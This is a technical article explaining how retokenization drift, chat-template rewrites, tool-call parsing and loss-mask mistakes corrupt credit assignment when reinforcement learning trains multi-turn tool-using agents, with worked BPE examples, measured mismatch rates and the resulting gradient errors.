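# Retokenization and loss-mask errors in multi-turn agent reinforcement learning

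## How an agent's conversation becomes a training update

Retokenization errors and loss-mask errors are faults in software that trains language models by reinforcement learning. During training, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the output of better attempts more probable and that of worse ones less probable. The update works on tokens, the numbered pieces of text that make up a model's input and output. A retokenization error occurs when the update uses different tokens from the ones the model produced, often even though both sets represent the same text. A loss-mask error occurs when the update treats tokens from another source, such as a search engine's output, as if the model had produced them. Both errors occur mainly when training agents, which are models that call tools over many turns, and neither normally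 stops the training run.

### From messages to tokens

A language model takes a list of tokens and returns, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, a program samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the list and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy, so the language model is a policy in which each action is one token.

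A tokenizer, a program with a fixed vocabulary that comes with the model, converts text into tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training models with tools, gives examples for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model's tokenizer converts the question "What's 2+2?" into seven tokens, numbered 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17 and 30. Token 17 stands for the digit 2 and token 10 for the plus sign. Decoding reverses the process by looking up the text for each number and joining the pieces.

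Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content, but the model can only continue a single sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the list into that sequence. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, the template lays the messages out in order and adds control tokens to mark where each one begins and ends. It can also add a generation prompt, the few tokens that open an assistant message. Without those tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Templates differ between models, even between models fine-tuned from the same base.

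### A rollout with a calculator

Training an agent involves three programs. The sampler is a fast inference engine that draws tokens from the policy. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools and manages the conversation. The trainer computes probabilities and gradients and updates the weights, which then go back to the sampler. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training an agent to work in a Linux terminal, observes that its sampler and trainer have the same parameters but little else in common. The harness between them stores parsed text.

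Suppose the user asks "What's 2+2?" and the harness provides a calculator. The attempt goes as follows, using the token lists that Hugging Face prints.

The template turns a standard system message and the question into 36 tokens, the last three of which open the assistant's message. (A real prompt would be longer, since it would also describe the calculator.) The sampler runs the model on these 36 tokens and draws 21 more. These decode to a marker that opens a tool call, the text `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expr": "2+2"}}`, a marker that closes the call, and a marker that ends the turn. The sampler stops when it draws the end-of-turn marker.

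The harness decodes the 21 tokens, finds the call in the text, runs the calculator and gets 4. It then wraps the result in the template's markers for a tool reply and opens a new assistant message. This takes 18 tokens, only one of which is the digit 4. The template also puts a newline after every end-of-turn marker, but the model never generated that newline because sampling stopped at the marker. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes the training framework Miles, notes the same missing newline for the later Qwen3 models.

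The sampler now runs the model on all 76 tokens so far and draws three more: "4", a full stop and the end-of-turn marker. A grader compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1. The whole attempt, from the prompt to the last token, is a rollout.

| Segment | Source | Tokens | Loss mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System text, question, opening of the assistant's message | harness and template | 36 | 0 |
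| Calculator call, up to the end-of-turn marker | policy | 21 | 1 |
| Newline after the marker | template | 1 | 0 |
| Calculator's reply in its markers, opening of the next message | tool and template | 18 | 0 |
| Answer, up to the end-of-turn marker | policy | 3 | 1 |

The last column is the loss mask, which has a one for each token that should enter the loss and a zero for every other token. Only 24 of the 79 tokens have a one, but all 79 go through the trainer because the model needs the earlier tokens as context. In a single pass, the model computes a probability distribution for each position, and the trainer takes the log-probability of the actual token there. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on an agent that queries databases, likewise describes keeping query results visible to later turns while excluding them from the objective.

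Real rollouts repeat this alternation many times. A typical software-repair task takes 30 to 50 turns, according to LMSYS, and Yang and colleagues' agent makes more than 300 tool calls on some tasks.

### The masked objective

Two algorithms dominate this kind of training, and they share most of their mathematics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant for language models that does without one of PPO's networks. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to use a search engine and wrote both objectives with a loss mask. Leaving out an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the trainer maximizes

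$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for the same task, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is all the tokens before it, including the prompt and any tool replies. The mask $m_{i,t}$ is the zero or one from the table.

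The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides the token's probability under the current weights, $\pi_\theta$, by its probability under the weights that sampled it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The ratio is 1 before any update. It moves away from 1 when the trainer takes several steps on one batch of rollouts, or when the sampler is still running on older weights. To limit this movement, the clip with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ removes a token's gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. If the ratio has instead fallen for a positive advantage or risen for a negative one, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the token keeps its full gradient.

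The advantage $A_{i,t}$ measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline, which in GRPO is the group's mean reward. *DeepSeekMath* divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and, when the only reward comes at the end, assigns the result to every token of the output. PPO instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the tokens so far, so its advantages can vary from token to token.

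The normalizer, $1/\sum_t m_{i,t}$, divides by the number of trained tokens in the rollout. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on post-training, presents this convention alongside two others, which divide by the number of trained tokens in the whole batch or by a fixed maximum length.

At a ratio of 1 the gradient of a single term, before the normalizer, is just

$$A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t}).$$

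A positive advantage raises the probability of the token $y_{i,t}$ after the context $y_{i,<t}$. Since the probabilities at each position add up to 1, the other tokens in the vocabulary together lose the same amount. The formula doesn't account for the text a token spells, so if "calculator" can be tokenized in two ways, rewarding one takes probability away from the other at the first token where they differ.

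### One reward, many tokens

Take two rollouts for the arithmetic question. In one the model calls the calculator, answers "4." and earns a reward of 1. In the other it skips the tool, answers "5." and earns 0. The baseline is the mean, 1/2, so the advantages are +1/2 and −1/2. (Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 1/2 here, would make them +1 and −1.)

In the successful rollout, each of the 24 sampled tokens receives +1/2, including the digits of the expression, the tool name, the JSON braces and the end-of-turn markers. In the failed rollout, each of the three tokens receives −1/2. The normalizer then divides by the number of trained tokens in each rollout, so each token has a weight of 1/48 in the first rollout and −1/6 in the second. The second weight is eight times as large in magnitude only because its rollout is shorter. Dividing by the batch's 27 trained tokens instead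 would give every token a weight of the same magnitude, 1/54.

The reward contains no information about which of the 24 tokens contributed to it. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes weighting all response tokens equally as common practice, and criticizes it. Equal weighting can still work when averaged over thousands of rollouts. A token that tends to appear in good rollouts gets more positive updates than negative ones, while the updates for an irrelevant token roughly cancel. But this relies on averaging over the choices the policy actually made, so if the trainer records some of them wrongly, more rollouts will not fix the error.

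### Three conditions for correct credit

For every place $t$ where the mask is one, three things have to hold.

- The token in the trainer's list is the token the sampler drew. Yang and colleagues call this token fidelity and write it as an equality of token numbers at each place that carries loss.
- The tokens before it are the ones the sampler had before it at the moment of drawing. LMSYS states this as a requirement on probabilities: the trainer must evaluate each sampled token under the same conditional distribution that produced it.
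- The policy did sample it. Yang and colleagues use the stricter version, in which the mask is one exactly where the policy sampled. Masking out a sampled token throws away some signal, but it does not hand credit to a token the policy never chose.

Each of these can fail in the calculator rollout. If the training code decodes the call to text and encodes it again, it may get different tokens for the same characters, which is called retokenization drift. The update then rewards a token sequence the model did not generate. If the template rewrites the first turn after the second has begun, the three answer tokens may be correct but follow a different context from the one the model had when it sampled them. If the mask is 1 over the tool's reply, the update rewards the policy for predicting the calculator's "4", which is not the policy's task.

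Retokenization and mask errors usually don't stop a trainer, because it can compute a finite log-probability for any token after any list of tokens. The loss is an ordinary number and the gradient has the right shape. Lambert lists mask mistakes, such as leaving prompt tokens in the loss, among the bugs where "training runs but learns the wrong thing". A mismatch in length is easier to notice. If the sampler stored 21 log-probabilities for the call and the re-encoded call has 20 tokens, the arrays no longer line up and the program may stop with an error, as in Hugging Face's example of a failing run. A re-encoding of the same length doesn't trigger this error.

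The sampler and trainer can compute slightly different probabilities even when the tokens, context and mask are all correct, because they do the arithmetic differently. This is a separate problem with its own remedies.

### Why the token numbers go missing

None of this was much of a worry when rollouts had a single turn. In *DeepSeekMath*, a rollout is one answer to one mathematics question, with no tool calls. Training code for such tasks could get the sampled token IDs directly by calling the low-level generate function of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*.

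Agent software uses a different interface, in which frameworks such as LangChain send a list of messages to a chat-completion service modelled on OpenAI's and receive a message in return. The service applies the chat template and parses tool calls into structured fields, so agent developers never have to deal with tokens. Historically, these services returned only strings. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning*, the documentation of a library for training existing agents, states that most agents built this way cannot tokenize text themselves.

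If the tokens of the stored messages differ from those of the rollout but spell the same answer, the difference hardly matters to someone using a product. *Agent Loop*, a page in the documentation of the training library verl, describes such a mismatch as not a serious problem when serving an agent but critical when training one. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models, adds that one cannot prove from messages alone what the policy sampled. A team that wants to train an existing agent therefore has to either capture the token IDs where the sampler produces them, as token-in, token-out designs do, or reconstruct them from the text and hope that the tokenizer returns the same ones.

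## Why re-encoding the same text can give different tokens

Whether re-encoding returns the sampled tokens depends on how the tokenizer builds and applies its vocabulary. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds long tokens by joining short ones. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a study of how models handle unusual tokenizations, describes the procedure.

### Building a small vocabulary

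The algorithm first splits text into bytes. In plain English text, each byte is a single letter, digit, space or punctuation mark. The algorithm then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary and repeats the process.

Suppose the text contains only the words HAVE (4 times), HAVOC (2), SAVING (3), PAVING (2), KING (4) and IN (4). I and N stand next to each other 13 times, more often than any other pair, so the first merge creates the token IN. Four more rounds give this list:

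| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I + N | 13 | IN |
| 2 | A + V | 11 | AV |
| 3 | IN + G | 9 | ING |
| 4 | H + AV | 6 | HAV |
| 5 | AV + ING | 5 | AVING |

To encode new text, the tokenizer cuts it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word HAVING, which was not in the training text, goes through these stages:

- Start: H + A + V + I + N + G
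- Merge 1: H + A + V + IN + G
- Merge 2: H + AV + IN + G
- Merge 3: H + AV + ING
- Merge 4: HAV + ING

Merge 5 joins AV and ING, but in HAVING, merge 4 has already joined the AV to the H, so the result is HAV + ING. SAVING has no H, so merge 4 doesn't apply and merge 5 produces S + AVING.

The research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* points out that merges add tokens to the vocabulary and never remove any, so H, AV and IN are still valid tokens after HAV and ING are added. There are ten ways to write HAVING with this small vocabulary, but the tokenizer produces only one of them. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

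### Decoding loses the boundaries

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, describe a tokenizer as a pair of functions, an encoder called enc and a decoder called dec. For any string, enc gives a single token sequence, the canonical encoding. Many sequences can decode to the same string, because joining the pieces discards the boundaries between them. Re-encoding fails for a sampled sequence $a$ when

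$$\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(a)) \neq a.$$

If $a$ is H + AVING, then dec(a) is the string HAVING, and enc turns that string into HAV + ING.

This can only happen if the sampler draws a sequence that the tokenizer would not produce. Developers encode the pretraining text with the tokenizer, so a model normally trains on canonical sequences, but nothing in the network enforces the merge rules. The softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Every non-canonical sequence therefore has some probability, though typically a small one, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. In the small example, AVING often follows a single letter (S or P) in the training text, so it is a plausible next token if the sampler draws H on its own.

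The experiments in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) suggest that the canonical encoding is in practice the most likely one. But Chatzi and colleagues prove that once a sequence is non-canonical, it stays non-canonical whatever token comes next. The chance that a whole output is canonical can therefore only fall as the output grows. The proof covers BPE and two other common algorithms. Real tokenizers also split text into word-like chunks before merging. For these tokenizers the proof needs an extra condition, which they meet except in some cases involving whitespace and English contractions.

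Non-canonical tokenizations also tend to cluster. Preliminary experiments in *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* found that each non-canonical token multiplies the odds of a non-canonical next word by 1.9 to 3.2. For Olmo-7B, the factor was 2.6 within two words and fell to 1.35 at thirty to sixty words. Chatzi and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4o mini translated long English texts into German. Once the model had written a word with a non-canonical tokenization, in 88% of cases it reused that tokenization every later time the word appeared.

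### Merges, moved boundaries and splits

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) sorts the changes by comparing token counts before and after re-encoding. A merge leaves fewer tokens, a split leaves more, and a moved boundary leaves the same number. The small vocabulary can produce all three kinds of change if a sixth merge rule, AVING + S, is added for the word SAVINGS.

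| Change | Sampled | Re-encoded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge | HAV + IN + G | HAV + ING |
| Moved boundary | H + AVING | HAV + ING |
| Split | H + AVINGS | HAV + ING + S |

Moved boundaries occur in practice. vLLM's article gives H + AVING becoming HAV + ING as its example of drift. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a later version of the library introduced in that article, gives the same example in lower case, with "h" and "aving" becoming "hav" and "ing" in a later prompt. NVIDIA's documentation page *On-Policy Corrections* lists two outcomes for a model that samples "Ski" and "nny". The pair may return as the single token "Skinny", a merge, or as "Skin" and "ny", a moved boundary. Encoding is deterministic, so one tokenizer can't produce both outcomes from the same text, and they must come from different vocabularies or different surrounding characters.

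### How often it happens

vLLM reports that such changes show up "constantly" in practice, while Hugging Face observes that the round trip usually gives the same tokens back. Dong and Qin counted. They drew 8 completions for each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 in all, from each of four models in three settings. One setting was the addition of three-digit numbers. The other two used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with and without a chat template. For every completion they decoded the sampled tokens, encoded the text again and compared the token numbers.

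| Setting | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.20% (4) | 0.05% (1) | 0 | 0.34% (7) |
| GSM8K | 4.05% (83) | 0.39% (8) | 0.05% (1) | 0.24% (5) |
| GSM8K with chat template | 5.18% (106) | 0.15% (3) | 0 | 0.05% (1) |

These counts leave out six completions whose differences had another cause. The length limit cut off three of them in the middle of a multi-byte character. In the other three, Llama wrote the name of a control token in ordinary tokens, and the tokenizer encoded that text as the control token itself.

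Of the 219 completions that changed, 189 came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The two Qwen3 models use the same vocabulary and rarely produced a mismatch, so vocabulary alone can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-0.5B is the smallest of the four models, but it was also trained differently from the others, so the audit can't show whether size is the reason.

Few tokens changed, even where many completions did. An affected completion differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and the differing tokens were at most 0.08% of those sampled in any setting. Dong and Qin found 274 separate stretches of differing tokens, of which 201 were merges, 65 were moved boundaries and 8 were splits. The moved boundaries, nearly a quarter of the stretches, kept the same number of tokens and would not cause a length mismatch.

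Looking for neighbouring tokens that could be joined into one is also an unreliable test. When Dong and Qin tried it on the same completions, it flagged 1,135, of which only 168 changed when re-encoded, and it missed 51 others that changed. Some flags are wrong because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so the tokenizer may leave two tokens separate even when the vocabulary has a token for their combined text. The test also misses changes because re-encoding can move a token boundary where no two neighbouring tokens could be joined.

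### Text from a tool next to text from the model

Re-encoding can also change tokens when each piece's tokenization is canonical on its own. If a model writes SAV and a tool supplies ING, the small tokenizer encodes the pieces separately as S + AV and ING. It encodes the joined string SAVING as S + AVING, so the token AVING contains text from both the model and the tool.

Dong and Qin compared separate and joint encoding on 1,301 GSM8K reference solutions, which contain calculator annotations. They treated everything up to the equals sign as the model's text and the result as the tool's. With both the Qwen2.5 and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, the tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, in 13 of the solutions. Each time, joint encoding merged the equals sign with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

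The test uses fixed reference solutions instead of rollouts, so it measures how often the boundary itself causes a token mismatch, which is about 0.2% of the time for this format. Many chat templates avoid the problem by putting control tokens between messages. These tokens don't merge with their neighbours, as Hugging Face notes for Qwen's markers. The risk is greater for an agent whose tool writes directly into the model's text.

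### Longer outputs, other languages and wider sampling

The completions in the audit were short, at most 24 tokens for addition and 200 for GSM8K. An agent may generate many thousands. If mismatches occurred independently and at a constant rate, a rollout 100 times as long as the completions in the worst setting would contain at least one with probability

$$1-(1-0.0518)^{100}\approx 0.995.$$

The same calculation gives 32% for the next-highest model's rate, 0.39%. The share of tokens affected would stay the same. Mismatches cluster, so the independence assumption is wrong and these figures are only a rough guide. They may still explain how vLLM and Hugging Face can both be right, because a mismatch can be rare per token and still turn up in most long rollouts.

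The audit's prompts were also in English. Chatzi and colleagues measured the share of non-canonical outputs on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| French | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| German | 22.3% | 29.4% |
| Swahili | 32.7% | 42.5% |

In one translation example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it divided the words "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. The tests covered only languages in Latin script. In most other scripts, a token often covers at most one character, which leaves little or no choice of where to divide the text.

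The English figure for Llama-3.1-8B is much higher than the 0.24% and 0.05% that Dong and Qin found for the same model on similar problems. Different sampling settings may explain part of the gap. Both groups used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but Dong and Qin also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Chatzi and colleagues drew from the full distribution, including the improbable tokens that top-p removes, and most non-canonical tokens are improbable. The prompts also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the lower rates may not apply to a team that trains on samples from the full distribution. A temperature above 1.0, which neither group tested, would make improbable tokens more likely.

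Chatzi and colleagues also tried to prevent non-canonical outputs. Their sampler rejects any token that would make the output non-canonical and draws another. On the German problems, Llama's accuracy was 37% with and without the restriction, while Qwen's was 62% with it and 63% without it. Speed was nearly the same. On some other tasks, the restricted sampler did slightly worse. The rejection rule also changes the distribution that tokens are drawn from, so in reinforcement learning the trainer would have to compute its probabilities under the same rule. The method does not address joint encoding at tool boundaries.

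### Rates in real agent runs

None of these figures comes from an agent working through a long task with tools, and nobody seems to have published a rate for one. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that could measure it. While training a coding agent, they compared the tokens of each new prompt with those already recorded. The system labels the link between two turns "Clean" if the tokens match, "Realign" if the first difference falls inside the model's latest output, and "Fork" if it falls earlier. Li and colleagues treat a rising share of Realign and Fork links as a warning that something in the agent has changed. That share would overstate pure retokenization, because a link also counts as Realign when the agent program has rewritten a tool call.

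Such rewriting changes the text as well as the tokens, and Dong and Qin's audit deliberately excludes it. They constructed a few cases separately. Re-applying a chat template preserved the text in 2 of 6 cases, and rewriting a tool call with sorted keys or compact spacing preserved it in none of 9.

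## How parsers, chat templates and agent programs rewrite earlier turns

Agent software usually does more than decode the model's output and re-encode it. As NVIDIA describes, a parser on the server turns the decoded text into message objects before the harness receives it. For the next turn, the harness sends back its whole list of messages, and the chat template writes them all out as text again. The policy's earlier turn can therefore appear in the next prompt with different text as well as different tokens.

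### One tool call, parsed and written out again

LMSYS traces a call to a tool named bash. The sampled tokens decode to compact JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`

The inference engine parses this string and stores the result in a structured field of the assistant's message. On the next turn, the template converts the field back to JSON with a standard function, which by default puts a space after every colon and comma:

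`{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`

The command is the same, but the added spaces make the text four characters longer. They also replace existing tokens, because in the Qwen vocabulary from the earlier calculator example, a space and the quotation mark after it form a single token, number 330.

The parsed object contains no record of the original spacing, so the template has no way to restore it. Other details can disappear in the same way:

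| Detail | Sampled text | Re-rendered text | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacing | `{"cmd":"ls"}` | `{"cmd": "ls"}` | The JSON function uses its own spacing |
| Key order | `{"path": "a.py", "line": 3}` | `{"line": 3, "path": "a.py"}` | Some software reorders the fields |
| Capital letters | `false` | `False` | Python writes the value with a capital letter |
| Empty fields | a parameter block with nothing in it | no block | The parsed object has no field for it |

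The third row comes from Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), an article introducing a library that converts conversations to tokens and back. The model wrote "false" for a parameter named dry_run. The server's parser turned the word into a Python boolean, which the template printed as "False". This happens with templates that write each value as plain text between tags. A template that writes the arguments as JSON would print "false", though it might change the spacing.

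A template can change the layout more visibly, as in NVIDIA's example, where a model writes a weather query on one line and the template spreads it over eight. No template can match every layout a model might sample, because each template's layout is fixed.

The result also depends on how the harness stores a tool call's arguments. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template inserts the arguments unchanged if they are already a string and otherwise converts them to JSON. The spacing inside the arguments therefore survives when the harness keeps the model's own string. Earlier templates always converted the arguments, so a string that was already JSON could be escaped twice, with an extra backslash before each quotation mark.

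Dong and Qin constructed nine tool-call cases, and the text changed in all of them. The design made this nearly certain, because sorting keys or compacting separators changes any text that isn't already sorted or compact. The cases show how such software changes a call, but not how often agents encounter these changes.

### Repairs that hide an error

Some parsers correct the model's action as well as changing its spacing. Microsoft warns that a tool-call parser may fix invalid JSON, which hides the model's mistake and keeps training from removing it. Prime Intellect found a similar problem in an agent program, the coding agent opencode, where a repair hook could change a call to "Bash" into a call to "bash", or generate an invalid call that the model never made.

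Suppose the policy leaves the closing brace off a JSON tool call. The parser adds the brace, the command runs and the rollout earns a reward of 1. If the trainer rebuilds the tokens from the stored message, they include the added brace, so the update raises the probability of a brace the policy never sampled. If the rollout instead fails for an unrelated reason, the update lowers the probability of that brace and pushes the policy away from valid JSON. In both cases the loss leaves out the malformed call, so the policy gets no direct penalty for writing it.

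Saving the sampled tokens corrects only part of this. The broken call is then in the loss, but it receives a positive advantage because the repaired version worked. A missing brace does no harm if the deployed agent has the same parser, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* argues for training through the deployment harness to keep training and deployment alike. The model would still do worse in any program that doesn't make the repair. Prime Intellect holds that a program may repair a call to run it, but shouldn't silently change the history. If it does rewrite something, it should record the rewrite as an event that the trainer can take into account.

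A parser can also damage a tool call. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports such a case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model solved 42% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62% in its release card. Some of its outputs had a misplaced control token, and the server's parser added the token's text to the tool's name. In one task, the model tried to read lines 340 to 380 of a file in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the harness rejected the garbled name. The model treated this as its own mistake and tried again. When that also failed, it ran a search instead.

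The malformed turn also remained in later prompts, because when the server encoded the history again, it turned the stray control token's text into several ordinary tokens instead of the single reserved one. The fix made the server return an explicit error, after which the harness sampled the turn again. The score rose to 64.64%.

This evaluation involved no weight updates, and the gain measures the harm from failed parsing, not from changed spacing. A corrected build of the server produced no such errors, which suggests that the server caused most of them. When the model causes the error, sampling again during training discards the malformed output, so the policy gets no signal to stop producing it unless the trainer keeps that output and penalizes it.

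### Templates that render the same turn differently later

A template can change an earlier turn even when the stored messages are intact. *Agent Lightning v1.0* expresses the problem for two parts of a conversation, $A$ and $B$, with $\|$ for joining end to end:

$$\mathrm{Template}(A \,\|\, B) \neq \mathrm{Template}(A)\,\|\,\mathrm{Template}(B).$$

The two sides can differ because a chat template is a small program with access to the whole message list. It can add a newline between two messages, or print some text only for the last message.

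Qwen3's template does the latter. When the user turns reasoning off, the template ends the prompt with an empty think block (an opening and a closing reasoning marker with nothing between them), and the model writes its tool call after that. But the template prints an empty block in an assistant turn only if that turn is the last in the conversation, as Hugging Face shows in its article on agent training. Once the harness adds the tool's reply, the turn is no longer last and the block disappears. This changes the context of the call even if the call's own tokens stay the same.

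Hugging Face tested how common this is by adding a tool result to a short dummy conversation in the templates of 19 model families. Only Qwen3's template changed the earlier text. This is reassuring for harnesses that add only tool messages, but the test didn't cover new user or system messages, so a template that passed could still rewrite earlier turns when one of those arrives.

Dong and Qin rendered a conversation with and without an additional turn and compared the part that the two versions should share. The text of that part stayed the same in only two of six template cases, a worse result than Hugging Face's. The difference may come from the choice of templates or of added turns, and six cases are too few to give a rate. In all six template cases and all nine tool-call cases, the tokens changed only when the text did, so these changes are visible in the text, unlike retokenization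 drift.

### Reasoning that disappears when a user message arrives

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer or call a tool. Because this text is long, many templates delete it from older turns to save context. Qwen3's template finds the latest user message that isn't a tool result, keeps the reasoning after it, and removes all reasoning before it. LMSYS reports that the default template of Kimi K2, another open model, follows the same rule.

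In an ordinary chat, this removes old reasoning when the user asks a new question. In an agent, user messages may arrive at every step, so reasoning can be removed at every step. Terminus-2, a harness for terminal tasks, sends the terminal's output as a user message, and other harnesses use user messages to report that a call failed to parse. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with their terminal agent, whose harness produced one user message for every observation.

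In a 40-turn rollout under these conditions, the prompt for the last turn contains the 39 earlier commands and their output but none of the reasoning behind them. If the trainer later renders the finished conversation in one go, the training sequence includes the reasoning for only the final turn. It omits the other 39 reasoning passages, even though the policy sampled them and the reward depended on them.

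DeepSeek has changed this rule between models. DeepSeek-R1 discarded its reasoning when a second round of messages arrived. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this forced the model to reason through the whole problem again after every tool call. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning when tool results arrive and discards it when a new user message arrives. It keeps the tool calls and their results in both cases. Roo Code and Terminus simulate tool interactions through user messages, so according to the report they may not get the full benefit of this change. The report recommends models without reasoning for such harnesses.

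According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the model also keeps reasoning across user messages if the conversation contains tool calls, but still deletes it in ordinary chat. The model's technical report, quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), connects the change to a context window of one million tokens. Longer windows weaken the original reason for deleting reasoning. But if a harness passes its commands as plain text, its message list may contain no tool calls, and the ordinary chat rule could still delete the reasoning.

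### More than one template for the same model

The sampler and trainer may use different chat templates. Microsoft gives the example of a Llama model with several templates in vLLM and one in Hugging Face's library. Such a mismatch can make any turn render differently, including turns with no tool call or reasoning. Microsoft considers this an implementation bug, unlike the loss of spacing, which happens even when every component works as designed.

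Templates can also differ within a model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained models of four sizes from one family to act as sellers. With reasoning off, the generation prompt had 10 tokens for the two smaller sizes and 14 for the two larger ones, whose template adds an empty reasoning section. The study kept each model's own template because the smaller models had not seen the longer prompt during instruction tuning. Its environment also had to insert the markers around the buyer's messages, so its code derived them from each model's tokenizer and checked them on a multi-turn conversation before training.

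A model's behaviour can depend on this kind of formatting even when the information is the same. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested three Qwen models with the conversation formatted either as separate messages in the model's own template or as a single user message containing the whole history. The model's own template scored about 6–8% higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool calling. Putting the whole history into one message is a much larger change than a missing space, so the result doesn't show how much the smaller differences matter.

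### Histories that the harness changes on purpose

When a conversation nears the context limit, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex replace dozens of earlier turns with a short summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes two versions. In the simpler one, a model receives the conversation with instructions to summarize what it has done, what it is working on and which user requests still apply. In the other, the harness first removes the reasoning from all but the last ten assistant turns, so the summary can draw on older tool calls and messages but not on the reasoning behind them.

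In *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training a search agent, the harness discards all earlier tool-call history and restarts the rollout when the context exceeds a set fraction of its budget. Prime Intellect lists milder changes, such as pruning old tool results and replacing images with summaries. A harness may also give part of the task to a sub-agent, which works in its own conversation and returns only a summary to the main agent. The main agent's history then omits the sub-agent's tokens, even though the final answer may depend on them.

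These practices affect most rollouts in some training runs. In the coding runs of *Agent Lightning v1.0*, only 36% of rollouts on average formed a single training sample, with each prompt continuing exactly from the tokens before it. That figure doesn't separate the effects of summaries and sub-agents from those of accidental token changes.

A trainer should handle accidental and intended changes differently. When a parser alters the spacing of a tool call, the change serves no purpose, and the agent would work just as well with the original tokens in the next prompt. Token-in, token-out designs therefore keep those tokens. Compaction shortens the history on purpose, and the policy samples its later turns after reading the summary. Restoring the full history during training would evaluate those turns in a context the policy did not have when it sampled them. NVIDIA treats such deliberate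 changes as a separate problem and describes training on them as an open research question.

Deleted reasoning is harder to classify. The model's developer deliberately wrote the template to delete it, but a team training an agent may not know that its harness triggers the deletion at every step. Prime Intellect says the deletion was once a sensible way to avoid overflowing the context window, but objects to it in reinforcement learning because the policy sampled the deleted tokens. Turning it off only for training would create a new mismatch, since the deployed model's histories would contain less reasoning than those it trained on.

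## What retokenization does to a policy update

Re-encoding or rewriting a turn can damage the gradient in two ways. The trainer may score a token that the policy never sampled, or it may score a sampled token conditioned on the wrong preceding tokens.

### Wrong targets and wrong contexts

Let $y$ be the list of tokens in the sampler and $z$ the list in the trainer. For one sampled token, the correct gradient term is

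$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

If re-encoding has changed the token itself, the trainer computes

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}),\qquad z_t \neq y_t,$$

and the gradient has a wrong target. If re-encoding has changed only something earlier in the list, the trainer computes

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid z_{<t}),\qquad z_{<t}\neq y_{<t},$$

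and a correct target has a wrong context.

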